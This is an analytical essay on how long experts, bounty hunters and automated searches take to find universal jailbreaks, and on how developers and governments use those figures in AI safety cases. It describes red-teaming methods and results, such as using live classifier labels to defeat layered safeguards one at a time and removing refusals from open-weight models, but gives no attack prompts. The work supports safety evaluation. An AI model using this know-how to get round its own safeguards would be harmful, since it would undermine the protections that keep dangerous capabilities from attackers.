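Practice is probably part of the explanation. Each winner needed at least 33 hours, but the 339 participants averaged about 11. In the first bounty, the 183 active participants averaged about 16 hours, so at most about half can have reached 33. If a universal jailbreak of the prototype also required that much practice, many of the 3,000 hours had almost no chance of producing one. A bounty in which 100 people work for 30 hours each may miss a jailbreak that 30 people would find by working for 100 hours each.

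Participants' skill also matters. The four winners contributed about 200 of the demonstration's 3,700 hours, or roughly 5%. If people of similar skill contributed 5% of the hours in the first bounty, they spent only 150 hours on it, and the upper limit on their rate is one find per 50 hours. A null result after 3,000 hours is therefore compatible with an expert needing little more than a week of full-time work. Some of the winners may have been lucky rather than unusually skilled, but a developer can't assume that the best participants are no faster than the average one.

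A developer could use the same facts to support a safety case about novices. Suppose 4 in every 339 attackers in the invented example could find a jailbreak in 50 hours, and the rest worked without AI. The average chance of success would be 0.54%, barely above the 0.50% without AI. But 4 in 339 probably understates how many attackers could find a jailbreak, since many participants who failed had just stopped trying. The calculation also assumes that attackers who find a jailbreak don't share their technique.

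Participants can also share ideas during a bounty or start from the same published ones. If half of the 3,000 hours on the prototype repeated what others had already tried, the limit would be closer to one per 500 hours than one per 1,000. But people who work together can combine partial successes, and a team found the one clear universal jailbreak in the demonstration.

The hours are estimates, and an error in them changes the limit by the same proportion. Attempts are easier to count. The second-generation classifiers faced 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak, which gives an upper limit of about one per 66,000 attempts. A person would need a long time to make that many attempts, but a program making one a second would need only about 18 hours. The program's attempts might be less inventive than a person's, and a provider that bans accounts would probably stop it early, but the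 developer would need evidence for both points.

### Whether the rewards and criteria were right

Skilled people may not take part if the reward is too low. Anthropic calculates that its top reward of $26,000 in 2025 would pay $520 an hour for a jailbreak that took 50 hours to find, but entrants don't know in advance that they will succeed. The $55,000 paid in the demonstration averages about $15 an hour over the 3,700 hours. In the first bounty, even at the upper limit of one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours, the $15,000 reward would have averaged no more than $15 an hour. A skilled tester could expect to earn more than these averages, but might still find better-paid work elsewhere.

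Paying only the first person to succeed weakens the incentive further, because someone who thinks a rival is ahead has a reason to stop. An attacker who wants the answers rather than the reward would carry on. Both companies have since raised their rewards. Anthropic monitors black markets partly to check whether universal jailbreaks sell for more there than it pays, and says it may increase its rewards if they do.

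A result also depends on what the company counts as a success. All four winners of the demonstration got every answer they asked for, but Anthropic counted only one of their methods as clearly universal. The distinction matters much more to an attacker who needs 200 answers, and would have to keep adapting a narrower technique, than to one who needs eight.

OpenAI requires a single prompt in a new chat, which excludes jailbreaks that take several exchanges to set up. Attackers could still use those, so if nobody meets OpenAI's requirement, that is weaker evidence of safety than if nobody succeeds under Anthropic's looser rules. OpenAI's test is closer to real use in another respect, because participants must avoid triggering moderation, whereas Anthropic's demonstration rewarded people for the answers they got, regardless of how many attempts were blocked first.

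Grading errors can matter when a bounty produces so few successes. In the demonstration, the automatic grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and about 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic found that rerunning the grader would have changed 0.26% of all outcomes. The company also regraded the submissions of two people who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth, because if either had been failed by mistake, there could have been five winners instead of four.

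Clymer and colleagues' testing method would avoid some of these problems, because contractors who earn a wage have a reason to continue even when they expect to fail. But the method requires the full distribution of testers' times. For the public demonstration, Anthropic has published the minimum and average times of the four winners, but not how long each of the other 335 participants kept trying.

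## What expert testers with inside access found

AISI has reported how long its own specialists took to break several systems, and their times are far shorter than the bounty totals. Xander Davies, whose team does this work, says in *State of Jailbreaks* that the team had jailbroken every model it tried. Over two years, it had worked with most of the leading developers, reporting attacks and helping to fix them.

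AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, also reports a universal jailbreak for every system tested. AISI adds that the jailbroken systems gave forbidden information about as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards would. In Anthropic's trial with novices, by contrast, a jailbroken model seemed to help no more than a web search. The loss of answer quality evidently varies between jailbreaks, so a cautious developer should assume that a skilled attacker can avoid most of it.

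The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's counterpart, has joined some of these tests. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the two institutes attacked several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found universal jailbreaks among other weaknesses, and Anthropic changed the system's architecture in response. We don't know how many hours the institutes spent, so we can't compare this result with those of Anthropic's bounties.

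### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI's best-known figure compares two unnamed leading systems released six months apart. In both tests, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to requests about biological misuse. Finding one took ten minutes on the first system and over seven hours on the second, roughly 40 times as long.

On the first system, the expert found and applied a weakness that was already public, but the second required inventing a new jailbreak. The 40-fold rise in time therefore partly reflects whether the developer had closed off known attacks. Closing them is still progress, because it forces attackers to do original work.

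AISI credits the progress to extra layers of safeguards at several companies. It lists safety training such as deliberative alignment, real-time monitoring such as Constitutional Classifiers, and faster fixes for reported jailbreaks. Companies introduced these measures together, so it's impossible to tell from the seven hours how much of the delay came from refusal training.

On a single model, Davies's team needed about five hours to jailbreak biological misuse requests but only about ten minutes for other harmful categories. AISI explains that developers may build some safeguards, such as additional monitoring models, against just one category of misuse, which leaves the other categories more dependent on the model's own refusals. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of refusals, because the developer may also have trained the model harder to refuse biology requests. It is still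 some of the most direct evidence available that refusals without dedicated additional safeguards delay an expert only briefly.

Models from different developers also vary in how long they take to jailbreak. Davies reports that some of the latest models took his team about 30 minutes and others about five hours. AISI found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak, even within a protected category. Those requests would be at zero on an evasion cost curve.

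More capable models were not much harder to attack. AISI compared models' scores on the GPQA science questions with how well they withstood attacks from a public competition it ran with the security company Gray Swan. GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the large gains to deliberate investment by developers, so a company can't assume its next model will resist jailbreaks better just because it is more capable.

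### Cyber safeguards in 2026

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak of the model's cybersecurity safeguards after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak elicited forbidden content for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in long agentic tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, which is based on AISI's account, also reports six hours.

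OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't check the final version because the one it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI reports that the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its other external testing. This is useful evidence about attacks OpenAI already knew of, but it can't replace a new attempt by the AISI team, which had broken the earlier version in six hours.

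OpenAI reports that persistent expert testers could make GPT-5.5 itself fail on biology, but that the safety reasoner identified the relevant high-priority jailbreaks. It doesn't say how many hours the testers spent or how hard they tried to deceive the reasoner as well as the model. The result is therefore limited evidence for relying on the safety reasoner rather than on the model itself.

AISI tested GPT-5.6 over several rounds, and OpenAI improved the safeguards in response to each round's findings. The testers had extensive grey-box access, meaning inside information that ordinary users lack. They could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and the safety reasoner's chain of thought, and they saw in real time how the classifiers labelled each attempt.

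Expert testers with inside access found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some of these worked throughout long tasks such as finding software flaws and developing exploits, and they appeared to preserve the model's scores on public tests of offensive cyber skill. This weakens OpenAI's argument about the effort long attacks require, because an attacker with one of these jailbreaks wouldn't need a new one at each turn.

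By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones. The published account doesn't give a time for each round, so readers can't tell whether the repairs were making the system harder to break. Successive times of two, six and twenty hours would mean that they were, while four hours every time would mean that OpenAI was removing individual attacks without making the next one harder to find.

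Four private red-teaming organisations also tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month before its release. They too could see the safety reasoner's chain of thought and the classifiers' labels. OpenAI says that before launch it mitigated everything they found.

### Models released since July

AISI's list of red-team publications, which runs to 23 November 2026, includes no test of misuse safeguards on a model released since July. Its September post about GPT-6 Astra covers attacks that the model carried out in simulations without authorisation, not jailbreaks by users. AISI may have tested the safeguards on newer models without publishing the results. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that AISI had until then shared its results mainly with government and AI companies.

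OpenAI says it tested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and ran new automated attacks. Retesting old jailbreaks matters because an update can undo an earlier fix. But AISI had predicted new jailbreaks similar to the old ones, and retesting the old ones can't show whether that prediction was right.

AISI has published more about what the newest models can do once the safeguards are off. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) describes a simulated company network that took AISI five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both completed the attack, and GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours without human help. The network had no human defenders, so the result doesn't show that the models could successfully attack a well-defended company. But it makes any jailbreak that leaves a model's skills intact more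 useful to an attacker.

CAISI's published contribution to the GPT-5.5 tests was also about capability. When the launch version refused a cyber request, CAISI's testers switched to a version with fewer refusals. That is a sensible way to measure capability, but it doesn't show how long the refusals would have delayed anyone.

### What automated search can show

Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia GPU, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. A thousand A100s would need about a month to do that much computing. The search combined several methods, including reinforcement learning. Its best result was the universal jailbreak that barely weakened GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI later blocked completely.

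A search like this can prove that a weakness exists and check whether a repair works. A developer can also repeat it after every update, which would be impractical with human experts. OpenAI planned to keep the search running after release.

OpenAI's automated search can't show how long a person would need to find a universal jailbreak. OpenAI doesn't say how many universal jailbreaks the search found or how quickly, so we can't calculate a discovery rate. Even with a rate, nobody knows how many GPU hours equal an hour of a skilled person's time. People and automated searches can also find different weaknesses, as they did in the contest run by Nasr and colleagues. Despite the scale of OpenAI's search, AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 in every round, but OpenAI doesn't say which rounds came after the repairs the search prompted.

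*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), a press release from the security research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes a second automated test, based on more than 60 published jailbreak techniques. FAR.AI combined the techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 attacks guided by experts, and tried them on four models. It counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as biology or cybersecurity.

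| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-guided attacks | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol all failed, so the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about one in 500. That limit applies only to attacks that FAR.AI's method would produce, and AISI's testers were free to invent others. FAR.AI accepts that a model can pass its test without being secure. The test is better at identifying weak models, because a model that fails can be broken with published techniques.

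Groups other than the developer can also automate the search for jailbreaks. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. So if a developer's own search finds nothing, an attacker with better methods may still find a jailbreak.

### Why experts took hours and bounties took thousands

The gap between the hours AISI reports and the thousands of hours spent in the bounties is smaller than it looks, because AISI reports only the time it took to succeed, while the bounty totals also include the time of everyone who failed. In Anthropic's public demonstration, participants spent about 3,700 hours, roughly 530 times AISI's seven, and produced one clear universal jailbreak. But the four people or teams who passed every level took 50 hours on average, about seven times as long as AISI's expert.

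Most of the apparent gap therefore comes from counting the hours of people who were less skilled, less lucky or less persistent. Several differences between the tests could explain the remaining sevenfold gap.

| Test | Subject | Reported inside information | What counted as success | Time taken by those who succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, later of two unnamed systems | Biological misuse | None reported | A high rate of compliance with harmful requests | Over 7 hours |
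| AISI, GPT-5.5 | Cybersecurity | None reported | Forbidden content for every malicious request supplied | 6 hours |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 | Cybersecurity | Policy wording, safety reasoner's chain of thought, live classifier labels | A universal jailbreak | Often within hours |
| Anthropic's public demonstration | Chemical weapons | None reported | Detailed answers to eight questions | At least 33 hours, 50 on average |

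FAR.AI's results suggest that expertise has a large effect even when everyone has the same published techniques. If each attack counts once, 6.3% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 1.8% and 46%. AISI's times also leave out the years its team spent learning. OpenAI similarly says its private testers build up techniques over many launches.

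Live classifier labels could save testers a great deal of time. Suppose a jailbreak has to get past three layers. Each layer responds to a different part of the prompt, and only one of 20 options for each part works. An outsider who learns only whether the whole attempt succeeded may have to try all 8,000 combinations. A tester who can see which layers blocked the attempt can solve them one at a time, in at most 60 attempts. Real layers are less tidy than this, and outsiders get some clues from how a system refuses. In 2025, OpenAI also gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its biology safeguards and versions of its models with some guardrails removed.

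**Freedom from bans.** OpenAI switched off some enforcement during those 2025 tests so that AISI could examine individual parts of the system. This probably explains little of the difference from Anthropic's demonstration, which didn't penalise blocked attempts either. It matters much more when comparing either test with a real attack. At one attempt a minute, the invented attacker who needs 200 answers would make 360 attempts during a six-hour search for a universal jailbreak. If the provider banned the account after every 50 failures and each ban delayed the attacker by two days, the search would take another 14 days, and the chance of success would fall from 5.84% to 2.9%.

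AISI finds it easier to jailbreak requests outside biological misuse, and suggests that categories with few harmless uses are easier to defend. Cybersecurity has many harmless uses, so the GPT-5.5 jailbreak, which took six hours in that field, might have taken longer in biology. But subject matter can't explain the seven-hour result, which came from a biology test, or why Anthropic's cyber bounty for Claude Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak.

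AISI's standard for a successful jailbreak doesn't look consistently lower than Anthropic's. For GPT-5.5, the jailbreak had to work on every request, and AISI generally reports answers close to unrestricted quality. Anthropic's participants could pass with about 63% of the detail in unrestricted answers. But AISI measured compliance when it compared the two unnamed systems, and it warns that this doesn't capture whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could use them.

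We can't tell from the published figures how much each difference contributed, because the tests differed in several ways at once and used different models. Davies himself also calls time a rough metric. A developer could measure each contribution by having equally skilled testers attack the same system with and without inside information, and by applying bans to half of each group.

### Matching the figures to attackers

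AISI's times apply to a well-funded group with its own jailbreak specialists, especially one that has obtained inside information from an employee or by theft. A few hours of work would not stop such a group, but its accounts can still attract attention. The safety case would therefore have to rely on monitoring and access controls, or on evidence that the group could do as much without the model.

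The bounty winners are a better guide to how long a skilled person with no inside information would need to find a jailbreak. Their 33 to 50 hours are a reasonable starting point, to which the developer should add delays from bans and patches. The bounty totals, which run to thousands of hours, help predict how soon somebody in a large crowd will find a jailbreak, rather than how long any single attacker would take.

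Once a jailbreak is public, what matters is how long an attacker takes to find and use it. The closest published figure is AISI's ten minutes on the earlier system, but that was an expert's time, and a beginner might be slower. According to Tom's Hardware, the Frontier Model Forum's draft framework allows for the possibility that a jailbreak is very hard to invent but very easy to copy.

There is no good figure for how long a novice working alone would take to break a well-defended system. AISI expects that a novice would take "far longer" than its expert's seven hours to develop a similar attack, but it doesn't estimate how much longer. Under Clymer and colleagues' method, a developer would treat the expert's time as a cautious minimum for novices. If AISI's experts had needed 500 hours, a developer could argue that novices would need at least that long unless someone helped them. But a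 minimum of six or seven hours barely changes the estimated risk.

A novice can use a jailbreak that someone else shares, so multiplying the expert's time by some factor for inexperience wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose a novice would take 40 times as long as AISI's expert, or 280 hours. In the invented example, the chance of success would then be about 1.05%, compared with 0.50% without AI. If there were also a one-in-five chance that a ready-made jailbreak was available for the whole project, the average would rise to about 2.1%, and the uplift would nearly triple. A developer relying on novices' lack of skill therefore needs measurements of how long novices take by themselves and how often they can get a working jailbreak from someone else, which neither AISI's tests nor the bounties provide.

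## How developers and governments have applied the argument

Developers have had to make release decisions without those measurements. Anthropic and OpenAI have published their reasons for releasing models that had reached, or might have reached, a capability threshold, and Google DeepMind has described how it would justify such a release. All three arguments include refusal training, but none relies mainly on it.

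### Anthropic's standard for ASL-3

Anthropic's policy requires safeguards that make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a dangerous capability. Anthropic took this to mean that it should identify the most likely ways AI could help someone obtain and use a CBRN weapon, and put significant obstacles in their way. It did not treat the requirement as a limit on expected harm because it thought nobody could yet estimate that harm from solid real-world statistics. It acknowledged that others might read the policy more strictly, for instance as requiring protection against unlikely threats too, but thought the downsides of doing this would be out of proportion to the benefits.

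A "significant obstacle" is a much looser standard than the threshold in Clymer and colleagues' safety case. Most people would consider needing fifty hours of skilled work to find a jailbreak a significant obstacle, yet in the invented example that requirement left about 71% of the uplift in place. Anthropic's policy also includes a stricter test, which requires red-teaming to show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to be able to consistently extract information that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe. The policy doesn't specify a probability for "highly unlikely".

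Anthropic then considered seven ways an attacker might get sustained help. The last column of this table is an assessment of what refusal training could contribute, and is not Anthropic's own.

| Route to sustained help | Why Anthropic expects it to be rare | What refusal training could add |
|---|---|---|
| A publicly known universal jailbreak | Classifiers are hard to defeat, and Anthropic can find and fix jailbreaks quickly | Little, since public jailbreaks already defeat most models' refusals |
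| A universal jailbreak the attacker finds alone | The attacker would have to find it well before everyone else who is looking | Some delay, if the jailbreak must defeat the model as well as the classifiers |
| A secret jailbreak bought from someone else | The seller would need buyers who never report it, and buying it risks detection | Almost none, because the seller has done the work |
| An exemption meant for trusted users | Anthropic vets these users and monitors them | Possibly a lot, because the classifiers don't restrict these users |
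| Stolen model weights | Security controls make theft very difficult | Little, because a thief can remove the refusals |
| A stolen model that someone else makes available | Anthropic would probably notice and act | Little, for the same reason |
| Harmless-looking questions that add up to real help | Anthropic designed its classifiers to catch these | Little, if the questions look harmless to the model too |

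Anthropic considers the first route the most important and the other six unlikely. Its reasoning about secret jailbreaks depends on new ones taking a long time to find. An attacker who could find one within hours, as AISI's experts later did with GPT-5.6, wouldn't need to stay ahead of the bug bounty participants, because they could replace each jailbreak soon after Anthropic fixed it.

Refusal training has a small part in this argument. Anthropic already required it under ASL-2. When the company wrote its ASL-3 commitment, almost anyone could easily find and use universal jailbreaks, and the new standard was meant to change that. The policy mentions "harm refusal techniques" as one way to build layered defences, so Anthropic could have used better refusals for this purpose, but it chose classifiers instead.

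A footnote about technical faults also indicates how little Anthropic relies on refusals. If the output classifiers went down and the model answered harmful requests as a result, Anthropic would treat this as worse than a universal jailbreak in circulation. The model would still have its refusal training, but Anthropic evidently doesn't count on that training to keep the risk acceptable until the classifiers are running again.

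The argument therefore depends on the classifiers covering the right subjects. Before release, Anthropic ran them on two public sets of questions related to dangerous biology, and they blocked 64.6% of one and 72.3% of the other. Anthropic did not aim for 100%, because both sets exclude the most hazardous questions. The classifiers blocked everything from Anthropic's own trial about planning an attack, and 99.7% of 10,000 prompts that combined harmful biology questions with known jailbreaks. These are good results on questions Anthropic had thought to ask, but they can't reveal a route to a weapon that its experts had overlooked.

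### OpenAI's argument for GPT-5.6

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Before releasing GPT-5.6, the company prepared an internal report on its safeguards, which its Safety Advisory Group used to make a recommendation. The company then decided the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI published a summary that leaves out details attackers could use, so outsiders can read about the safeguards and many test results but cannot see an estimate of the remaining risk or the level of risk OpenAI would have considered too high.

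The published argument is that severe harm takes many successful steps, and that the safeguards put barriers throughout that process. OpenAI gives refusals more credit than Anthropic does, calling them a strong safeguard that works alongside monitoring, access controls and later enforcement. But in biology it accepted slightly weaker refusals than GPT-5.5's in return for far fewer needless refusals. This trade was reasonable if OpenAI expected its other safeguards to catch the additional unsafe answers, but it would have been hard to defend for a dangerous model with no safeguard except refusals.

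OpenAI says some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and that it wants attackers to need considerable time and effort to find them. AISI's experts, who had inside information, often needed only hours, and AISI expected to find more jailbreaks like those it had reported. The case for release must therefore depend on outsiders taking longer than AISI did to find jailbreaks, and on OpenAI detecting and stopping those who succeed.

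The argument about long chains is also weaker for attacks on poorly protected targets, which OpenAI says it wants to prevent as well. In AISI's tests, Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. AISI concluded that Sol could attack at least small business networks with weak security, once it had access and was told to attack. Against such a network, an attacker with a working jailbreak would face few obstacles beyond OpenAI's safeguards.

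OpenAI also cites GPT-5.6's usefulness to defenders as a reason for broad access. This may be a good reason to release the model, but it falls outside a safety case like Clymer and colleagues', which compares added risk with a threshold and doesn't count benefits. If a developer would release a model whose added risk exceeds the threshold because it helps defenders enough, the threshold no longer determines whether the model is released, and the developer should explain how it weighs benefits against risk.

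### Google DeepMind's reasons for combining safeguards

Shah and colleagues set out a research plan rather than a case for releasing a particular model, but they explain more directly than Anthropic or OpenAI why a developer shouldn't rely on refusals. They doubt that training can ever make a model completely robust to jailbreaks. Researchers have written more than 9,000 papers over a decade on making image classifiers robust, and someone with full access to a classifier can still fool it easily. For text, researchers may not even be able to tell when they have succeeded, because finding the prompts that would defeat a model is itself very hard.

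The comparison with image classifiers is imperfect, since customers of a hosted model don't have full access to it. The difficulty of checking refusals is a more serious problem for a safety case, because a developer could train excellent refusals and still lack evidence that they were good enough. Classifiers built from language models have the same problem, so Shah and colleagues recommend combining methods that tend to fail in different ways, including human review, which is slow but may be harder to exploit.

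They also propose a way to test the resulting argument. The red team picks an assumption that the written safety case depends on and looks for cases where the assumption fails. The developer then decides whether the argument still holds. Because real attackers may try much harder than the red team, the red team might get full knowledge of the safeguards or face looser classifier thresholds.

A developer that relies on refusal training in a safety case has to state what it assumes the training achieves. A single jailbreak would refute the assumption that a model will refuse every request about a particular pathogen. It is more realistic to assume that a novice would need at least 100 hours to get past the refusals, but the red team would then have to measure how long novices take, and developers have mostly not published such measurements.

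Shah and colleagues propose that the red team test every way of accessing the model. Some developers let customers train a hosted model further on their own data, and training on even harmless-looking data can remove the model's refusals. Evidence about how well refusals withstand prompts therefore doesn't apply to customers who can retrain the model.

### A model protected mainly by refusals

GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, is the closest example of a highly capable model that depends mainly on refusals. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for Chrome in 50 of 410 runs, compared with 56 for Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic also cited a September 2026 CAISI report that found GLM-5.3's ability to automate exploits was similar to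 that of Mythos.

As released, GLM-5.3 refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models did. But two methods of bypassing the refusals without changing the weights succeeded 64% and 92% of the time. When Anthropic altered the weights to remove the refusals, the model refused only 6% of requests.

Anthropic competes with Zhipu and was calling for regulation at the time, so it had a stake in these results. However, the results are consistent with research by Arditi and colleagues, who removed refusals from 13 other open models.

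Zhipu does not appear to have published a safety case claiming that GLM-5.3's refusals keep risk acceptably low, so it would be unfair to treat the model as a failed attempt at one. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't stop users from removing classifiers, but it could defend the release with arguments about benefits or uplift that don't depend on refusals working. For example, it could argue that defenders benefit from the same abilities, or that few attackers have the computing power needed to run the full model. The second argument is weaker for GLM-5.3-Flash, a lighter version that linked several known flaws into a working exploit for about $20 in usage charges.

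In FAR.AI's tests, universal jailbreaks for the hosted models Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 to find. That doesn't prove their developers relied on refusals, because a product with weak classifiers would also fail these tests. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard consisting only of defences that other leading developers already use, so a developer that fell short of it could hardly claim that the missing defences were impractical.

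### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government tested Anthropic's argument in June 2026. After Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, Amazon researchers got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised broader concerns about frontier models with US officials. On 12 June, the Department of Commerce barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or the less restricted Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone.

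The government's reasoning is known mainly through other people's accounts. The restriction on foreign nationals suggests the government was concerned that the bypass would give foreign attackers some of the hacking ability Anthropic had reserved for vetted users. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept that ability from the public. Someone had got past part of those safeguards within three days, and nobody could know immediately how much further the technique might go. A temporary restriction is easier to justify by that risk than by the flaws the researchers found.

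Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". It disagreed that this justified recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and argued that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers. After reviewing Amazon's report, Anthropic said that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration of an exploit.

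All of this comes from Anthropic, whose product was off the market. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agreed that the bypass was minor at most, but admitted knowing very little about the specifics. Anthropic also reported that CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, which had imposed the restriction, so this would be a significant concession if Anthropic reported it accurately. But strong safeguards can still have a serious weakness, and CAISI's reported opinion doesn't settle how serious this bypass was.

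Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the flaws in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could do. If a researcher used a jailbreak to find five flaws that weaker models could also find, those models might still be unable to find the sixth. A better test would be to apply the technique to tasks that only Mythos 5 can complete and see whether Fable 5 completes them too. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the only tests it describes are on the flaws in Amazon's report.

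The bypass is also weak evidence about refusal training. Anthropic says it gave access only to routine defensive work that the classifiers block as a precaution. The model may never have been trained to refuse that work, in which case it answered as intended once the request got past the classifiers.

Anthropic says its retrained classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 69 attempts would have about a 50% chance of getting at least one through. Anthropic says the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker.

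The government removed the restrictions in stages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that the government first let a group of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic dates that approval to 26 June. The government lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the public regained access the next day. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but it came back first, to users the government had approved. The government seems to have trusted control over who used the model more than the safeguards on its answers.

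Anthropic has since promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards. Earlier access might not have prevented the dispute, because the government had already helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. Anthropic had said at launch that it expected people to find some jailbreaks, so it saw a narrow one as consistent with its case for release, while the government saw it as reason enough to restrict the model. They had no agreed way to decide how serious a jailbreak had to be before the case for release failed.

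### How the severity scale works

In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale scores each jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
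- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill an attacker who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. SecurityBrief UK explains that the score depends on whether it is already public, can be found through ordinary red-teaming, or requires specialist work.

The total of the four scores puts a jailbreak at one of five levels: informational (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated informational. Reviewers cannot lower the calculated level, but they can raise it, for example if a narrow jailbreak reveals a serious new flaw in widely used software or if the developer has no quick way to fix the jailbreak.

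The scores in this table are invented, and they assume that every axis runs from 0 to 4.

| Jailbreak | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease of weaponisation | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow bypass that only does what weaker models can do | 0 | not scored | not scored | not scored | 0 |
| Narrow jailbreak that works on one serious flaw, posted online | 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 11 |
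| Universal jailbreak that took experts months to find, reported in confidence | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| The same universal jailbreak after someone publishes it | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 14 |

If Anthropic is right about the Amazon bypass, the bypass belongs in the first row. The second and third rows show that, because the scores are added together, a narrow jailbreak that anyone can copy may score higher than a universal one that only its finder knows about. This is sensible for a team deciding what to fix first. In a safety case, the secret universal jailbreak would be more worrying, because it shows that the whole capability is accessible, and the developer can't rule out that someone else has found it.

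The Frontier Model Forum's similar framework, published in November, gives capability gain more influence over the final rating. Tom's Hardware reports that the capability gain score sets both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, so a jailbreak that adds little capability can't get a high rating just because it is easy to find. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

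### Whether the scale can show that a safety case has failed

A safety case needs a failure criterion, meaning a result stated in advance that would show the argument no longer holds and require the developer to act. A developer could use the CJS scale as a common way to describe jailbreaks in such a criterion, but would still have to say which level is unacceptable, how long a jailbreak of that level may keep working, and what it will do if one works for longer.

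Anthropic has committed to a specific response only for the most severe jailbreaks. It will start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms one. Its example is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banking systems. A safety case should fail well before that point, since its purpose is to keep such attacks unlikely.

Anthropic's ASL-3 report comes closer to setting a usable limit. It forecasts that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks will be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. Anthropic could turn the looser end of that forecast, one day in five, into a rule by promising to restrict access whenever such jailbreaks had been available on more than 18 days in any 90. Outsiders could check this, at least for jailbreaks that became public. The company says only that it would consider burdensome remedies if such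 jailbreaks were available far more often than it expects. Separately, if it learns of a change that could seriously weaken its argument, a designated officer must investigate and take corrective action within 30 days.

The 18-day rule would suit a biological project that needs advice over several months, but it would work much less well for cyberattacks, because an AI agent might finish the harmful work on the first day. The CJS scale covers only cybersecurity, where a useful limit might have to be a few hours or a number of successful attacks.

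The developer would also have to define a universal jailbreak precisely. In Anthropic's ASL-3 report, a jailbreak is universal if it works for most questions within one domain. The think tank CNAS (2026) uses the term for added text that works across many different requests, including ones in unrelated domains. Without a fixed definition, a company that had promised to act on any universal jailbreak could avoid acting on one that worked only for hacking by adopting CNAS's definition after it was found.

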